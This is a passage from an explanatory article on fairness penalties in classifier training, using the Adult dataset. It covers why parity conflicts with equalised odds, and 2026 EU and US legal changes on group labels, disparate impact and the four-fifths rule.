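Conditioning on the label leaves less data for each estimate. About a quarter of the people in Adult have positive labels, so a batch of 128 contains about 32 of them. With eight groups, the average error from chance alone rises from 0.027 nats for parity to 7/64, or 0.11 nats, for equal opportunity. The sample can be too small even with the full dataset. If a group has 680 members and a tenth have high incomes, its equal-opportunity estimate depends on 68 people.

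Monnier and colleagues got weaker results for equal opportunity on Adult, particularly for non-white groups, and attributed them to this shortage. To bring every pair of groups within 0.2 of each other, they needed a penalty weight of about 12.6, roughly 80 times the weight needed for parity.

### Why parity and equalised odds conflict

When label rates differ, no useful classifier with a yes-or-no label and prediction can satisfy both parity and equalised odds. Let t be the rate of positive predictions among people with positive labels, and f the rate among people with negative labels. Equalised odds makes t and f the same in both groups. If r is a group's share of positive labels, its overall rate of positive predictions is

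t r + f(1 − r) = f + (t − f) r.

The parity gap is therefore

|t − f| · |r_A − r_B|.

If the label rates differ, the gap is zero only when t = f. The classifier then gives positive predictions equally often to people with positive and negative labels, so its predictions are independent of the label. With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and label rates of 60% and 40%, the selection rates are 56% and 44%.

Parity and equal opportunity can both hold, because equal opportunity does not restrict f. The matched selection in the table satisfies both. It includes every suitable applicant and a third of the unsuitable applicants in group B, but no unsuitable applicants in group A.

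### A penalty on the wrong quantity

Monnier and colleagues tested what happens to other fairness criteria when training penalises only differences in overall accuracy between groups. Their penalty was I(1{ŷ = y};s), where 1{ŷ = y} is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. On Adult, with eight groups, the differences in accuracy shrank to zero as the weight on the penalty grew. The parity gaps improved only slightly, and the gaps in equal opportunity became much worse for some pairs of groups.

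Accuracy can be equal across groups despite such gaps because it counts both kinds of error alike. In Adult, a classifier that predicts a low income for every woman is correct for 88.7% of women. Among men, 31.0% have high incomes, and the classifier can reach the same accuracy by identifying about 64% of these high earners and making no other mistakes. The mutual information between correctness and sex is then zero, but the classifier identifies no high-earning women, and the parity gap is about 0.20.

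For the model trained without a penalty, the mutual information was 0.0037 nats for parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for accuracy. Monnier and colleagues infer that this model is less biased in accuracy than in parity, but the comparison is uncertain because the measures have no common scale.

### Attribute labels and the law

All these penalties need people's group labels during training. European Union data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation, though it has exceptions, and it does not give sex or age the same special protection.

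The AI Act already had an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, extends it to organisations that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The new Article 4a, as set out in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation's informal title, permits the processing only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The organisation must also:

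- restrict access to the data and protect it, for example with pseudonyms;
- keep it from other parties;
- record why it was needed;
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Training with a fairness penalty appears to fit this exception, but the ban on sharing could make outside audits harder, and deletion could hinder later checks. The article does not say which fairness criterion to use. Separately, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that would make personal data more widely available for AI training.

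US policy has moved against disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied. It singled out the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses.

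The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The opinion does not bind the courts, and rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, under which individuals can bring their own cases.

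These changes could also affect how willing US companies are to train for parity. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases. It argues that such liability effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Opponents could make a similar argument against a penalty that uses race in training, even if the finished model does not take race as an input.

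Group labels may also become scarcer. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending employers' demographic reports. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), tens of thousands of private employers must file them each year. The reports cover workforces rather than applicants, but ending them would remove one reason for employers to keep demographic data.

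### The four-fifths rule and a limit in nats

The Uniform Guidelines are also the source of the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. According to Mondaq, an employer that fails this test has had to show with a formal validation study that its procedure is job-related. The rule has therefore triggered scrutiny, whereas a mutual-information penalty acts on every difference in rates.

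The two measures can disagree about the same employer. Suppose it has two equally large groups of applicants and changes how many people it invites:

| Invitation rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | Fails | 0.020 |
| 90% and 75% | 0.83 | Passes | 0.020 |
| 6% and 3% | 0.50 | Fails | 0.003 |

A mutual information limit of 0.005 nats would reject the first two policies and accept the third, although the third invites one group half as often as the other. Unlike mutual information, the ratio depends on whether one counts invitations or rejections. If 90% of the first group and 75% of the second are invited, the ratio of invitation rates passes, but the second group's rejection rate is 2.5 times the first's.

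No single limit on mutual information reproduces the four-fifths rule. If the highest rate is 60%, the rule allows the other group's rate to fall to 48%, which corresponds to 0.0073 nats. If the highest rate is 6%, the rule allows 4.8%, which corresponds to 0.00035 nats, a limit about 20 times stricter. The limit also falls when one group is small, because small groups have little weight in mutual information, while the ratio of the rates does not depend on group size. A developer who has to meet the four-fifths rule should check that ratio directly.
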